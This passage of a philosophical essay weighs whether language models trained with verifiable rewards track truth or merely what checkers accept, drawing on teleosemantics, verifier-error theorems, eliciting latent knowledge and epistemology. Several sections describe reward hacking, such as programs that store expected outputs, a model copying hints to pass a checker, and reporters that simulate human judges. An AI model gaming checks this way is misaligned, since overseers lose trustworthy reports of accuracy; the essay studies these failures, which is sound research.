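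The Swamp LLM also shows a limit of the argument. It would add exactly as well as its trained twin, so anyone who wanted correct totals could use either. Having a function also does not guarantee success, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a fairly inaccurate model could have states about the world. They do not claim that models know or understand anything. Teleosemantics can therefore explain why a wrong total counts as the model's error, but we need other evidence that the model is good at avoiding such errors.

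### Flies, black dots and accepted answers

A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at other small, dark, moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were flies, so selection for catching flies was also selection for catching small, dark, moving things. This leaves it unclear which of the two is represented by the state that triggers the frog's tongue. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that appealing to functions cannot settle questions like this, an objection that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses in its account of teleosemantics. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives a similar case from neuroscience, in which the activity of certain neurons might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

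RLVR may have selected the model's states for producing true answers or for producing answers the checker accepts. If the checker made no mistakes during training, the history of rewards fits both explanations equally well.

Teleosemantic theories differ on what the frog's state represents. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the representation and asks what had to be true for that system's response to be useful. Swallowing a dark dot helped keep frogs alive only if the dot was food, so the frog's state represents food. For a trained model, the same reasoning suggests that the state represents the checker's acceptance rather than truth, because the model received the full reward for any answer the checker accepted, true or false, and nothing for any answer it rejected.

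Karen Neander instead considers which features of the environment a state has the function of responding to. Her approach suggests that the frog represents something small, dark and moving, which many philosophers find disappointing, but it suits the competence view better. The addition model receives two numbers but not the checker's code, and it learns nothing about the verdict before it answers. A state that responds to whether the units add up to ten or more is responding to a fact about the numbers, whatever later happens to the total. This argument is weaker when the question contains clues to what the checker will accept, as when a programming task includes its tests.

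Another reply is that developers select for truth and use the checker's acceptance only as a means. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that design choices in AI are a form of selection, as they are for other human artefacts. Developers choose a checker because it usually accepts right answers, and they may discard a model that they catch cheating. This reply is reasonable, but developers can select only against errors they notice, and they cannot identify those errors from the reward records alone.

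Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about determinate content are misguided, provided that theories of representation are judged as scientific explanations. In a later blog post, they add that a model's states may have partly "alien" contents that match no human concept. Perhaps the frog's state, too, represents neither "fly" nor "dot". But this reply considerably weakens the competence view, because the dispute here is about whether training produces sensitivity to truth or to acceptance. If the history of selection leaves that open, the competence view has to rely on what the model does when truth and acceptance differ.

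### Why the update might favour good reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They prove that under certain conditions, RLVR makes logically accurate and complete reasoning traces more common, even when the checker looks only at the final answer.

Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that rest on correct reasoning. Let *a* be the probability that the checker accepts an answer when the reasoning is correct, and *b* the probability that it accepts one when the reasoning is incorrect. Wen and colleagues assume that the checker accepts all the right answers and no others, but the algebra is the same for any checker that gives scores of 1 and 0. In a large group of answers, the average score is

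$$m = pa + (1-p)b$$

Answers with correct reasoning have an average score of *a*, so on average they stand above the group by

$$a - m = (1-p)(a-b)$$

Answers with incorrect reasoning have an average score of *b*, and their distance from the group's average is

$$b - m = -p(a-b)$$

The update divides both distances by the standard deviation *s*, which is the square root of *m*(1 − *m*) for scores of 1 and 0. Since *s* is positive, dividing by it does not change the signs. If *a* is greater than *b*, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning has a negative one, so the update makes correct reasoning more likely.

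Suppose that only 20% of the model's answers rest on correct reasoning, and that the checker accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 18 with correct reasoning and rejects 2, and it accepts 24 with incorrect reasoning and rejects 56. Most of the rewards go to incorrect reasoning, but the rejections of incorrect reasoning outweigh them, so its average advantage is −0.24, compared with +0.97 for correct reasoning.

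Suppose instead that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9. This could happen in programming if honest solutions to hard problems often contained a small bug, while programs that stored the expected outputs usually passed.

| | *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with correct reasoning | 20% | 20% |
| Average score, *m* | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Standard deviation, *s* | 0.49 | 0.37 |
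| Average advantage of correct reasoning | +0.97 | −0.65 |
| Average advantage of incorrect reasoning | −0.24 | +0.16 |

The signs reverse, and the same update now makes correct reasoning rarer, even though the model earns twice the average reward it earned in the first case.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that *a* exceeds *b*, which Wen and colleagues call "logical coherence". They argue that training on huge amounts of text has given models strong logical habits, so good reasoning usually leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning. The assumption is very plausible for a mathematics problem with a long numerical answer, which mistaken reasoning will rarely reach, but less plausible for a yes-or-no question, where bad reasoning can be right half the time, or for a program with weak tests. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail,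 and that training could then reinforce biases that lead to right answers by coincidence.

Training tends to make any feature more common if it appears more often in accepted answers than in rejected ones, and the algebra applies to all such features, not only correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues themselves use the same argument to explain why DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer answers during training. They replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short", assume that long answers are more often right, and conclude that training favours length.

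The average for incorrect reasoning can also hide a successful shortcut. Suppose that in the first case, 5 of the 80 answers with incorrect reasoning come from a shortcut that the checker always accepts, while it accepts only about a quarter of the other 75. Overall, *b* is still 0.3, so the theorem's assumption holds. But the shortcut's advantage is +1.18, higher than the +0.97 for correct reasoning.

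The equation for population shares gives a rough idea of what could happen next, although real network updates are messier. If each kind of answer kept its acceptance rate, correct reasoning would rise from 20% to 71% in four rounds. By then the shortcut would have displaced most other bad reasoning, and *b* would have risen above *a*. Correct reasoning would then start to decline, and the shortcut would overtake it in the fourteenth round. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between *a* and *b* to widen during training, which would happen if no such shortcut existed.

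The theorem still helps the competence view because it counters the objection that a reward based only on final answers cannot improve reasoning. It also turns a vague disagreement into a question about two rates that researchers can estimate for a given set of problems and a given checker. The theorem covers only the questions used in training, but Wen and colleagues report measurements suggesting that better reasoning carries over to new questions.

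### The comparison with schoolchildren

Children often learn arithmetic by doing exercises and checking their answers against a key. When they can do new sums reliably, people say they know how to add. If learning from a key does not prevent a child from knowing arithmetic, it is hard to see why it should prevent a model. Anyone who says the child knows arithmetic but the model does not has to point to some other difference between them.

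One possible difference is that the child learns, whereas training only shapes the model, but this contrast is less sharp than it seems. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) rejects the word "learning" for the training of language models and describes that training as a very fast form of evolution. But B. F. Skinner explicitly based his theory of how rewards shape an individual's behaviour on Darwinian selection. If Skinner was even partly right, some human learning is also selection, and people do not usually think that this stops it from producing knowledge.

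Another possible difference is that the child has other sources of information. A teacher explains why a 1 moves to the next column, and the child can count apples to check a total. The model depends entirely on what people have written and on the rewards it received. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who compare a model's text with human testimony, accept that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case. It may matter less in arithmetic, because a model can check a sum by subtracting and its training text contains many explanations of carrying.

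The best reply to the comparison with a child is that full marks are weaker evidence of competence in a model. Suppose a pupil always carries, even when it is wrong to, but gets full marks because the exercises never expose the mistake. A teacher would probably conclude that the pupil can add, but would withdraw that judgement on seeing 847 as the answer to 312 + 425. Full marks are only evidence of competence, and they are good evidence about children because teachers know a lot about how children usually come to get sums right. Nobody has the same experience with neural networks, which can take in far more examples than a child can and may find regularities in the exercises that no teacher would notice.

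A child who can add also doesn't rely entirely on the key. If the key misprints 933 as 923, a confident pupil will redo the sum, get 933 again and suspect the key. The pupil treats the key as evidence of a total that doesn't depend on what the key lists. We wouldn't say that a pupil who learned to reproduce the key's misprints knew those sums, even if the pupil got high marks.

Defenders of the competence view can accept all this. The comparison still refutes the claim that training against a checker could never produce knowledge, because very similar training produces it in people. But it supports crediting a particular model with knowledge only if that model resembles the pupil who would question a misprint, and we can't tell whether it does from a record of correct answers checked against a correct key.

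## The case that the model learns only what the checker accepts

According to the checker-satisfaction view, training against a checker never gives a model an independent way to find the right answer and so notice the checker's mistakes, because every accepted answer earns the same reward whether it is true or not. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) formalize this argument as a set of theorems in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

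### When accepted errors spread

Moya and colleagues sort a model's possible answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. For simplicity, they assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Two numbers then describe how training is going: the probability *p* that the checker accepts an answer, and the share *q* of accepted answers that are errors. The average reward is *p*, so a model with *p* = 0.9 gets the same average reward whether all, half or none of its accepted answers are correct.

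Training therefore pushes *p* up, but what happens to *q* depends on the network. All the answers come from the same internal numbers, so a change that makes one answer more likely also affects the others. For each group, let *s* be the direction of change in those numbers that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Using *G* for correct answers, *H* for accepted errors and *N* for rejected answers, Moya and colleagues prove that the share of errors grows exactly when

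$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The first term, "leakage", is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose that in a programming task the rejected programs are mostly long, the correct ones are shorter, and the ones that merely store the expected outputs are shorter still. A model that learns to write shorter programs will then move towards storing outputs. Leakage can also be negative. If correct programs handle more cases than rejected ones, and programs that store outputs handle hardly any, learning to handle more cases moves the model away from storing outputs.

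The second term, "hack bias", is never negative. Wrong answers that the checker accepts contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers.

A small simulation shows leakage and hack bias competing. It had eight prompts with 48 possible answers each, and the checker initially accepted two thirds of the model's answers. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at four times the share of errors.

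| Initial share of errors | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |

The reward rose in all three cases. In the middle one, errors made up a growing share of the accepted answers, but correctness still improved for a while because the checker was accepting more answers overall. Wen and colleagues' theorem about correct reasoning does not apply here, since it requires the checker to accept one kind of answer more often than the other, and this checker always accepts both.

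### One training record, two possible truths

Consider a single question with three possible answers. The checker accepts A and B and rejects C, and the model starts by giving A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. Moya and colleagues work out the equations for the simplest possible network, which has one adjustable number per answer. In that network, whichever accepted answer is more common gains on the other. Following the equations until the checker accepts 99% of answers gives these results:

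| Answer | Checker's verdict | Before training | After training | If B is the true answer | If A is the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | 30% | 28% | Accepted error | Correct |
| B | Accepted | 40% | 71% | Correct | Accepted error |
| C | Rejected | 30% | 1% | Wrong | Wrong |

If B is true, training has raised the model's accuracy from 40% to 71%. If A is true, accuracy has fallen from 30% to 28% while the reward has risen from 70% to 99%, a mild case of reward hacking. Larger networks do not necessarily favour the more common answer in this way, but the next point applies to them too.

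Moya and colleagues prove that the training record has the same probability distribution whether or not some of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. The model starts from the same state in both cases, so with the same random choices it produces the same first answer. The checker gives the same verdict, the procedure makes the same update, and the second step begins from the same state. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The record contains every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the model's internal numbers, probabilities and gradients at every step. An alarm that relies on this record alone will therefore go off exactly as often when there are no accepted errors as when there are many.

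Knowing that errors exist doesn't help. A monitor that labels B correct is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two cases must add up to 1, so it errs at least half the time in at least one of them.

The record also can't be used to guarantee a repair. An adjustment that makes A rarer without making B rarer removes errors if B is true, but removes correct answers if A is true. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model has the same limit. It restricts how far the error rate can move from the reference copy's rate, but not whether it rises or falls.

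### Does it follow that the model does not track the truth?

A model that tracked the truth would change its answers if the facts changed. But if a checker accepts answer A and rejects answer B, the training run is the same whether A or B is true, and so are the finished model and all its answers. The model's answers therefore seem to depend only on what the checker accepts.

But exchanging A and B in a proof represents someone's ignorance of which accepted answers meet the intended standard, not a change in the facts, whereas Nozick's conditions concern nearby situations. The sum of 347 and 586 could not have been anything but 933, so the checker could not have been wrong to accept 933. Similarly, a program's text determines what it returns for the input 7, and we could make that output wrong only by changing the program or the task. A country could have had a different capital, but then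 the training text would probably have been different too, whereas the theorem holds the starting model fixed.

The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every assignment of right and wrong that fits the verdicts, even absurd ones. Moya and colleagues say that a monitor can succeed on a particular task if it knows something that excludes the alternatives. For example, anyone who can add can see from the record that 933 is right. If the possibility of an exchange were enough to rule out truth-tracking, it would rule it out for children too, because a pupil's exercises and marks are also compatible with an answer key full of mistakes.

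A model may bring similar knowledge to its training. In the three-answer network, training strengthened whichever accepted answer was already ahead, so it would have strengthened the true answer if that one had started ahead. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it. For example, models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and some patterns in their internal activity correlate with truth. This evidence is limited, since it dates from 2022 and classifiers for such patterns have failed on simple negations, but it makes a starting preference for truth plausible in subjects that the training text covers well.

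This defence weakens the competence view, because it attributes the model's preference for true answers to the training text. A narrower version of the checker-satisfaction view is hard to dispute. The reward favours accepted answers over rejected ones, so when the checker accepts both a true answer and a false one, the reward does not favour the true one. If the checker accepts only correct answers, a model that prefers accepted answers needs no separate preference for truth to do well on the training questions.

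### Breaking the tie with audits

The theorems allow for information from outside the checker. Moya and colleagues consider audits, in which someone establishes whether a particular accepted answer is correct. An audit that finds B wrong rules out every possibility in which B is right.

The method finds the change to the network that would make the audited errors rarer, then removes the part of that change that would affect how fast acceptance rises. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any probability that the rest of the change takes from errors goes to correct answers.

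The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong ones before them, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before RLVR, the model learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject.

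After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

The experiment made the shortcut unusually easy to find, so it is weak evidence about how often models go wrong in practice. But it does show that a high training score can be a poor guide to accuracy. The model that copied hints and the two that followed the rules all passed the checker at least 95% of the time, yet their accuracy differed by more than 90 percentage points.

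A defender of the checker-satisfaction view could answer that an audit is just another checker. The audited model has learned to produce whatever both the original checker and the auditor accept, so the same problem remains for any wrong answers that fool both. This is correct, and the guarantees of Moya and colleagues assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. But each independent source of evidence leaves fewer wrong answers that could pass every check, and people's knowledge also depends on sources that can err.

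Some methods try to get this extra information without anyone labelling answers as right or wrong. Peer prediction scores an informant's answer by how much it helps to predict what another informant will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a 2026 paper, uses this score as a reward in experiments covering 37,079 questions with the correct answers removed. The reward restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost when it was trained to deceive. This is consistent with the theorems, since the second informant supplies information that the checker's verdicts lack. The method relies on the informants agreeing because they have both noticed the truth, so it may reward a misconception that they share.

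### Two reporters with the same score

The same kind of tie appears in an older problem about questioning an AI system. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show if the machinery carries out a given plan. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some would replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the footage correctly in those cases, the system must in some sense register that the real diamond has gone. Its owners therefore train a second part, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can reward its answers only in cases simple enough for people to know what happened.

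One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. Another, the human simulator, answers with what a person who saw the footage would believe. In every training case the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. When a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who supply the training answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

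Better training data helps, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it may not be enough. A person could operate the machinery, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Those answers would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an ideal observer who looks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss tricks that only the machine understands. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a similar concern that if someone who saw only a model's outputs could have produced the training data, simulating that person is the easiest strategy. To avoid this, it uses data produced by another model that can see the hidden instructions behind each output.

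Changing how the reporter is scored can also fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state, which the human simulator largely ignores. But a bad reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then be sensitive to the state without revealing what the predictor had computed.

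In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results that apply to any evaluator, human or not. Their example is a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's judgements. If the engineer makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every model that is optimal under the training reward in all circumstances will predict the engineer's judgement instead of honestly reporting its own. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on harder code, a training method may still produce a model that predicts the engineer's judgement, provided the method has no preference among equally optimal models.

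The first result is about ideal models, and real ones fall well short of the optimum. The second shows that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is. Real training methods favor some procedures over others because networks learn them more easily. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way to answer, but found it unclear which reporter would result from training.

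The argument from the two reporters is much stronger for human raters and model judges than for exact answer keys. An engineer's habits, or a judge model's tendency to score confident prose highly, may be easier to predict than the truth. The addition model has no access to the answer key, so predicting the key is no easier than adding, unless the key contains mistakes with a simple pattern.

### Indifference to truth

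The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who do not care what is true. In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, because a program designed to predict plausible words is indifferent to whether they are true. Their basic charge does not require the program to have motives, and in a *Correction* (2024) to their article they say they are not confident that chatbots have intentions. A critic objects in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Times Higher Education) that the three misunderstand both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one.

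DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, attributes models' indifference to truth to later training, when people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters tend to like confident, complete answers and to mark down admissions of ignorance. A model with no access to shipping records may therefore answer a question about when a package will arrive by saying it should take three to five business days. DeVilling objects that the reward measures the impression an answer makes, so truth affects the reward only through that impression.

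Neither argument applies directly to a reward for correctness. Under an answer key, 923 gets no credit, however confident or polite the explanation is. DeVilling proposes fixing indifference by making the reward depend on evidence, and RLVR with a good checker partly does this.

Training against a checker can still encourage a model to assert things it has little reason to believe. Under a 1-or-0 reward for the final answer, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. When the checker is a judge model, the reward is again a form of approval, with a network in place of the human rater. And if a checker accepts both A and B, both earn the same reward, as DeVilling describes.

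A model could be completely indifferent to the truth and still be very good at finding it. A quiz contestant may care only about the prize money, but if the questions are hard and there is no way to cheat, the contestant still has to know the answers. Frankfurt's concept of bullshit concerns whether a speaker cares about the truth, not how reliably the speaker gets things right. Rewarding a model for getting its answers accepted can therefore train it to find the truth, as long as that is the easiest way to get them accepted.

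### Does selection for success favour truth?

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga makes a similar argument about human minds. He argues that if evolution is unguided, we have no reason to trust our own faculties, because natural selection rewards behaviour that helps organisms survive, whatever they believe. In his best-known example, an early human wants to pet a tiger and believes that the way to do it is to run away, so his false belief saves his life. Plantinga concludes that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism, the view that there are no gods or other supernatural beings, has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including those two.

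An accepted answer is like behaviour that aids survival, and the procedure that produced it is like the belief behind that behaviour. The model that always carries is like the man who runs from the tiger, because its faulty rule earns full reward on the training sums.

Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, finds several faults in Plantinga's argument. Plantinga gives each belief of an imaginary early organism a 50% chance of being true, and concludes that a large number of them are very unlikely to all be true. This is a poor test of reliability, because even if a process is right 99% of the time, the chance that 1,000 independent beliefs from it are all true is only about 1 in 23,000. In choosing 50%, Plantinga also assumes that the organism's beliefs carry no information about its surroundings, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

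Marques Segundo adds that selection needs variation. A football club choosing among goalkeepers of very different reliability would not hire the worst one just because a team can win with a bad goalkeeper. Likewise, a faulty procedure can earn full reward, but whether training selects it depends on which other procedures the model tries and how often the checker rejects each of them.

Plantinga points out that many organisms survive without beliefs. In *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, Boudry and Vlerick (2014) reply that most organisms also survive without wings, but a bird still needs good ones. Similarly, once a species relies on beliefs to guide its actions, false beliefs become harmful.

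Their second reply is about how a belief's content relates to its effects. Plantinga sometimes writes as if a brain state could keep its effects while its content changed. Boudry and Vlerick compare this to swapping the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator. The circuit behind each key still works as before, and the circuit, not the label, determines which key is the key for 3. In a more careful version of the argument, Plantinga keeps the content fixed and says that the state causes the same behaviour whether the belief is true or false. Boudry and Vlerick accept this but deny that it makes truth irrelevant. Someone who believes that a mushroom is safe will eat it in either case, but will survive only if the belief is true.

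The mushroom reply works for RLVR whenever the checker rejects wrong answers. The model that always carries will write 847 for 312 + 425 and lose the reward. The reply fails for errors the checker accepts, because they do no harm until training is over. Boudry and Vlerick allow for something similar in nature, where false beliefs can survive selection if accuracy takes too many resources or if one kind of mistake is much less harmful than another. They quote Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett's view that survival's "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances". In RLVR, researchers can measure a comparable rate, the share of accepted answers that are correct. It can be close to 100% for an exact answer key, but it was about 2% for the model that learned to copy hints in the digit task.

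Finally, Boudry and Vlerick reply that our considered beliefs may still be reliable even if our unaided faculties are unreliable in some areas. People use instruments, mathematics and one another's criticism to find and correct their mistakes. That process produced the theory of evolution, which contradicted many people's intuitions about species. A language model can also run tests, use a calculator or submit a proof to a proof assistant. These checks can make its answers more reliable without changing what the network learned in training.

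## The view that competence belongs to the model and its checks together

On the combined-system view, the ability to correct mistakes belongs to the model and its live checks together. A model asked for a Fibonacci function can write one and stop, or it can also run the code, get 55 instead of 13 for input 7, and fix the error. The network is the same in both cases, but the mistake can lead to a correction only when the model runs the code.

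Reynolds (2026) gives the most developed account of this kind in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, arguing that a system can represent a fact without being able to notice its own mistakes about it. He does not dispute Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that a model's internal states can represent the world. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, likewise argues that a model may refer to things successfully and still produce false statements about them.

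### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds assesses a model together with whatever prompts, records, tools, checkers and human reviewers are active for a particular task, and he calls this combination an "arrangement". He calls an output "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a discrepancy between the two can affect what the arrangement produces or accepts.

The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same thing, and could be true, whether the figure came from a calibrated laboratory test or from a model that produced it because such figures are common in laboratory reports. If it came from the test, a different sample would have given a different reading, and later checks could expose an error. If it came from the model, the sample had no influence on it.

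A model inherits some answerability from the people who corrected many errors in the practices that produced its training text. Reynolds calls this "derivative" answerability, and it depends on what the corrections were for. A model trained on propaganda inherits the effects of many revisions, but their purpose was to make the text more persuasive.

Answerability is "live" only if a new discrepancy between the output and the facts can affect the output at the time the model answers. If a country moves its capital after training ends, a model answering alone will keep naming the old one, but a model with a search tool may find the new one.

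### Five conditions for correcting an error

An arrangement has "corrective control" when it has working ways to detect and repair new errors. Reynolds says this requires five features, and illustrates them with a thermometer connected to a monitor that checks it against a separate standard. The monitor correctly reports that the thermometer has drifted, but people ignore every alert, so the error is detected but not repaired.

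| Feature | What it requires | The thermometer | A model that runs its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target access | Relevant facts reach the arrangement | The drift affects what the monitor receives | Running the function shows what it returns |
| Detectability | The arrangement can compare its output with a standard | The monitor consults the separate standard | The tests list the expected values |
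| Independence | The check does not simply repeat the error | The standard does not drift with the thermometer | The tests do not share the model's misunderstanding |
| Attribution | The discrepancy is specific enough to guide a response | The alert identifies the drift | The message gives the failing input and both values |
| Effective uptake | The arrangement can improve the output in time | Missing, because nobody acts on the alerts | The model rewrites the function |

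Reynolds counts the people who ignore the alerts as part of the arrangement, so he concludes that it cannot correct itself, rather than that it can but rarely does. An arrangement that rarely errs, by contrast, may have full corrective control but rarely use it. The features come in degrees, but each must be present to at least some degree, and they must be connected. For example, an accurate sensor and a diligent reviewer correct nothing if the reviewer never sees the sensor's readings.

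The model and its checks together can also correct only the errors that the checks detect. If the tests cover only inputs 0, 1 and 10, they won't detect a wrong result for 7, so that error won't trigger a correction.

Even when evidence reaches a model, the model may not use it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 runs of models doing scientific tasks, such as identifying the ions in a solution. In 68% of the traces, the model gathered a result but did not take it into account. Evidence against a hypothesis led to a revised belief in only 26%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better. *The Library Theorem* (2026) similarly treats a model with an indexed file store as a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only if the model consults the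 files.

The experiment with scientific tasks also raises a difficulty for the combined-system view. In a statistical model of success on the tasks, the network's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The scaffold, the software that prompts the network and passes its requests to tools, accounted for 1.5%. If competence belonged to the whole arrangement, one might expect the scaffold to matter more. But Ríos-García and colleagues compared two scaffolds that both gave the networks tools, so the 1.5% figure does not show what would happen without tools. The results do suggest that effective uptake, which Reynolds assigns to the arrangement, depends heavily on the network.

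### What remains when training ends

All five features can be present during training against a checker. The checker compares each answer with an independent standard, and the update changes the network in response. Attribution is often crude, since a reward for the final answer applies equally to every token. Reynolds concludes that the training loop corrects the model's outputs, but only for the targets its checker covers and only while the loop runs.

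The finished model keeps the effects of those corrections but loses the process that made them. Reynolds says a model trained on arithmetic against a checker still cannot confirm whether a figure it produces today is right. He nevertheless thinks a checker's verdict is different from approval. Tests and proof checkers apply a criterion that does not depend on what human raters like, so training against them can strengthen inherited answerability.

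A fault that the checker never exposed can therefore persist. If all the training sums needed both carries, the model that always carries can keep giving 847 for 312 + 425 indefinitely once it works without the checker.

A model that learned to add properly also has no live check, but it seldom needs one. Reynolds distinguishes this kind of reliability from corrective control, so his argument is compatible with the competence view. A model can keep a stable disposition to get sums right after training, even if it cannot discover on its own where that disposition fails. His argument therefore does not establish the stronger claim that the model has no competence of its own.

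### Reflective knowledge

A simple script could discard every program that fails its tests and request another from the model. This would give the model and script together a crude form of corrective control. The accepted programs would be right more often, but neither the script nor the model would need to understand why any of them worked.

This would fall short of the highest standard of knowledge described in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024). That standard, "reflective knowledge", requires reliability, but also access to the reasons for a belief and an awareness that one formed it in a reliable way. For example, someone can accept on authority that there are transfinite numbers, which measure infinite sizes, but only someone who understands the proof can justify the claim. Hila grants that language models have something like Sosa's animal knowledge,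 but denies that they have access to the reasons behind it.

Hila's description of models as transmitting information that people have already justified is out of date, because it does not fit GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions to open Erdős problems. A model that writes a new proof has at least produced reasons, though it may not understand them, and they may have played no part in producing its answer.

Hila also accepts that nobody can meet the reflective standard for most of what they believe. Structural engineers rely on equations that others have proved, and commuters rely on the engineers. Justification is therefore spread across a community, as long as its members understand the reasons in their own fields and keep evaluating the sources they rely on in other fields. This supports a version of the combined-system view in which the system must include someone who understands the reasons, as well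 as a model and a set of tests.

### Drawing a conclusion because of the evidence

*“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, observes that research on reasoning traces mostly studies patterns of input and output. In the philosophical tradition, to infer something, a thinker must interpret the evidence in a certain way and draw the conclusion because of that interpretation. This is an exercise of "epistemic agency", roughly control over what one believes.

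Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives a precise version called the Taking Condition. To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and draw it because of that. He imagines a habitually depressed person for whom the thought "I am having so much fun" always triggers the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the person has not inferred the second from the first.

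Similarly, a failed test can cause a new program to appear without anything treating the failure as evidence, as with the script that keeps requesting programs. But a model that reads "expected 13, got 55" and rewrites the line that returns 55 looks much more like a thinker responding to a reason.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager argue in *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) that if models think at all, they probably only associate one thought with another, and associations do not respond to reasons. For example, someone who was sick after eating a fish dish may still feel nauseated by its smell after learning that poison was to blame. They classify training with human ratings as counterconditioning, in which low scores discourage a response. Training against a checker fits that description too, because the update changes the network without offering it a reason. But they also deny that anything said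 to a model in conversation is rational persuasion, which is harder to accept when a model reads about a specific failure and makes the appropriate repair.

The Taking Condition may also be too strong. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" The child has inferred who is there, but probably has no concept of one thing supporting another. If that is right, a model could infer that its code is wrong without representing the failed test as support for that conclusion. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, define an epistemic AI agent by what it does, whether or not it forms justified beliefs. This definition suits their interest in how AI affects public knowledge, but it does not show who or what has the competence.

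### Where the system ends

Reynolds counts a check as part of the arrangement only if it can still affect the output's acceptance, correction or use within a stated period. A reviewer who can block faulty code is included, but someone who finds the fault after that period is not. Without this limit, the arrangement would take in every user complaint, editor's rejection and journal retraction, and every chatbot would have the corrective powers of human science. The benefit of a correction may also be brief. In a chat without stored memory, a user can get a mistake corrected, but the correction does not carry over to the next conversation.

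The boundary therefore depends on the task and the period. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose of a drug. If a nurse will administer it within a minute, there may be no live check, but if the dose is in a draft guideline, experts may have months to find the error. This is a sensible way to predict which errors will go uncorrected, but it means that the same model giving the same answer can belong to a system with corrective control or to one without it. It also brings back the generality problem, since someone must choose how to describe the process. Reynolds accepts this and requires researchers to settle on a description before they see the results.

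A bolder idea is that the checks become part of a mind. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner reliably consults it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI, noting that a capacity missing from a model may appear in the larger system around it. But Clark and Chalmers also required the owner to automatically accept the notebook's contents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic acceptance as the main way teams of people and AI fail, and concludes that a person who uses a model well consults it without making it part of their mind. Reynolds's view does not require the model and its checks to form a mind, but their corrective control does not amount to knowledge unless someone or something has that knowledge.

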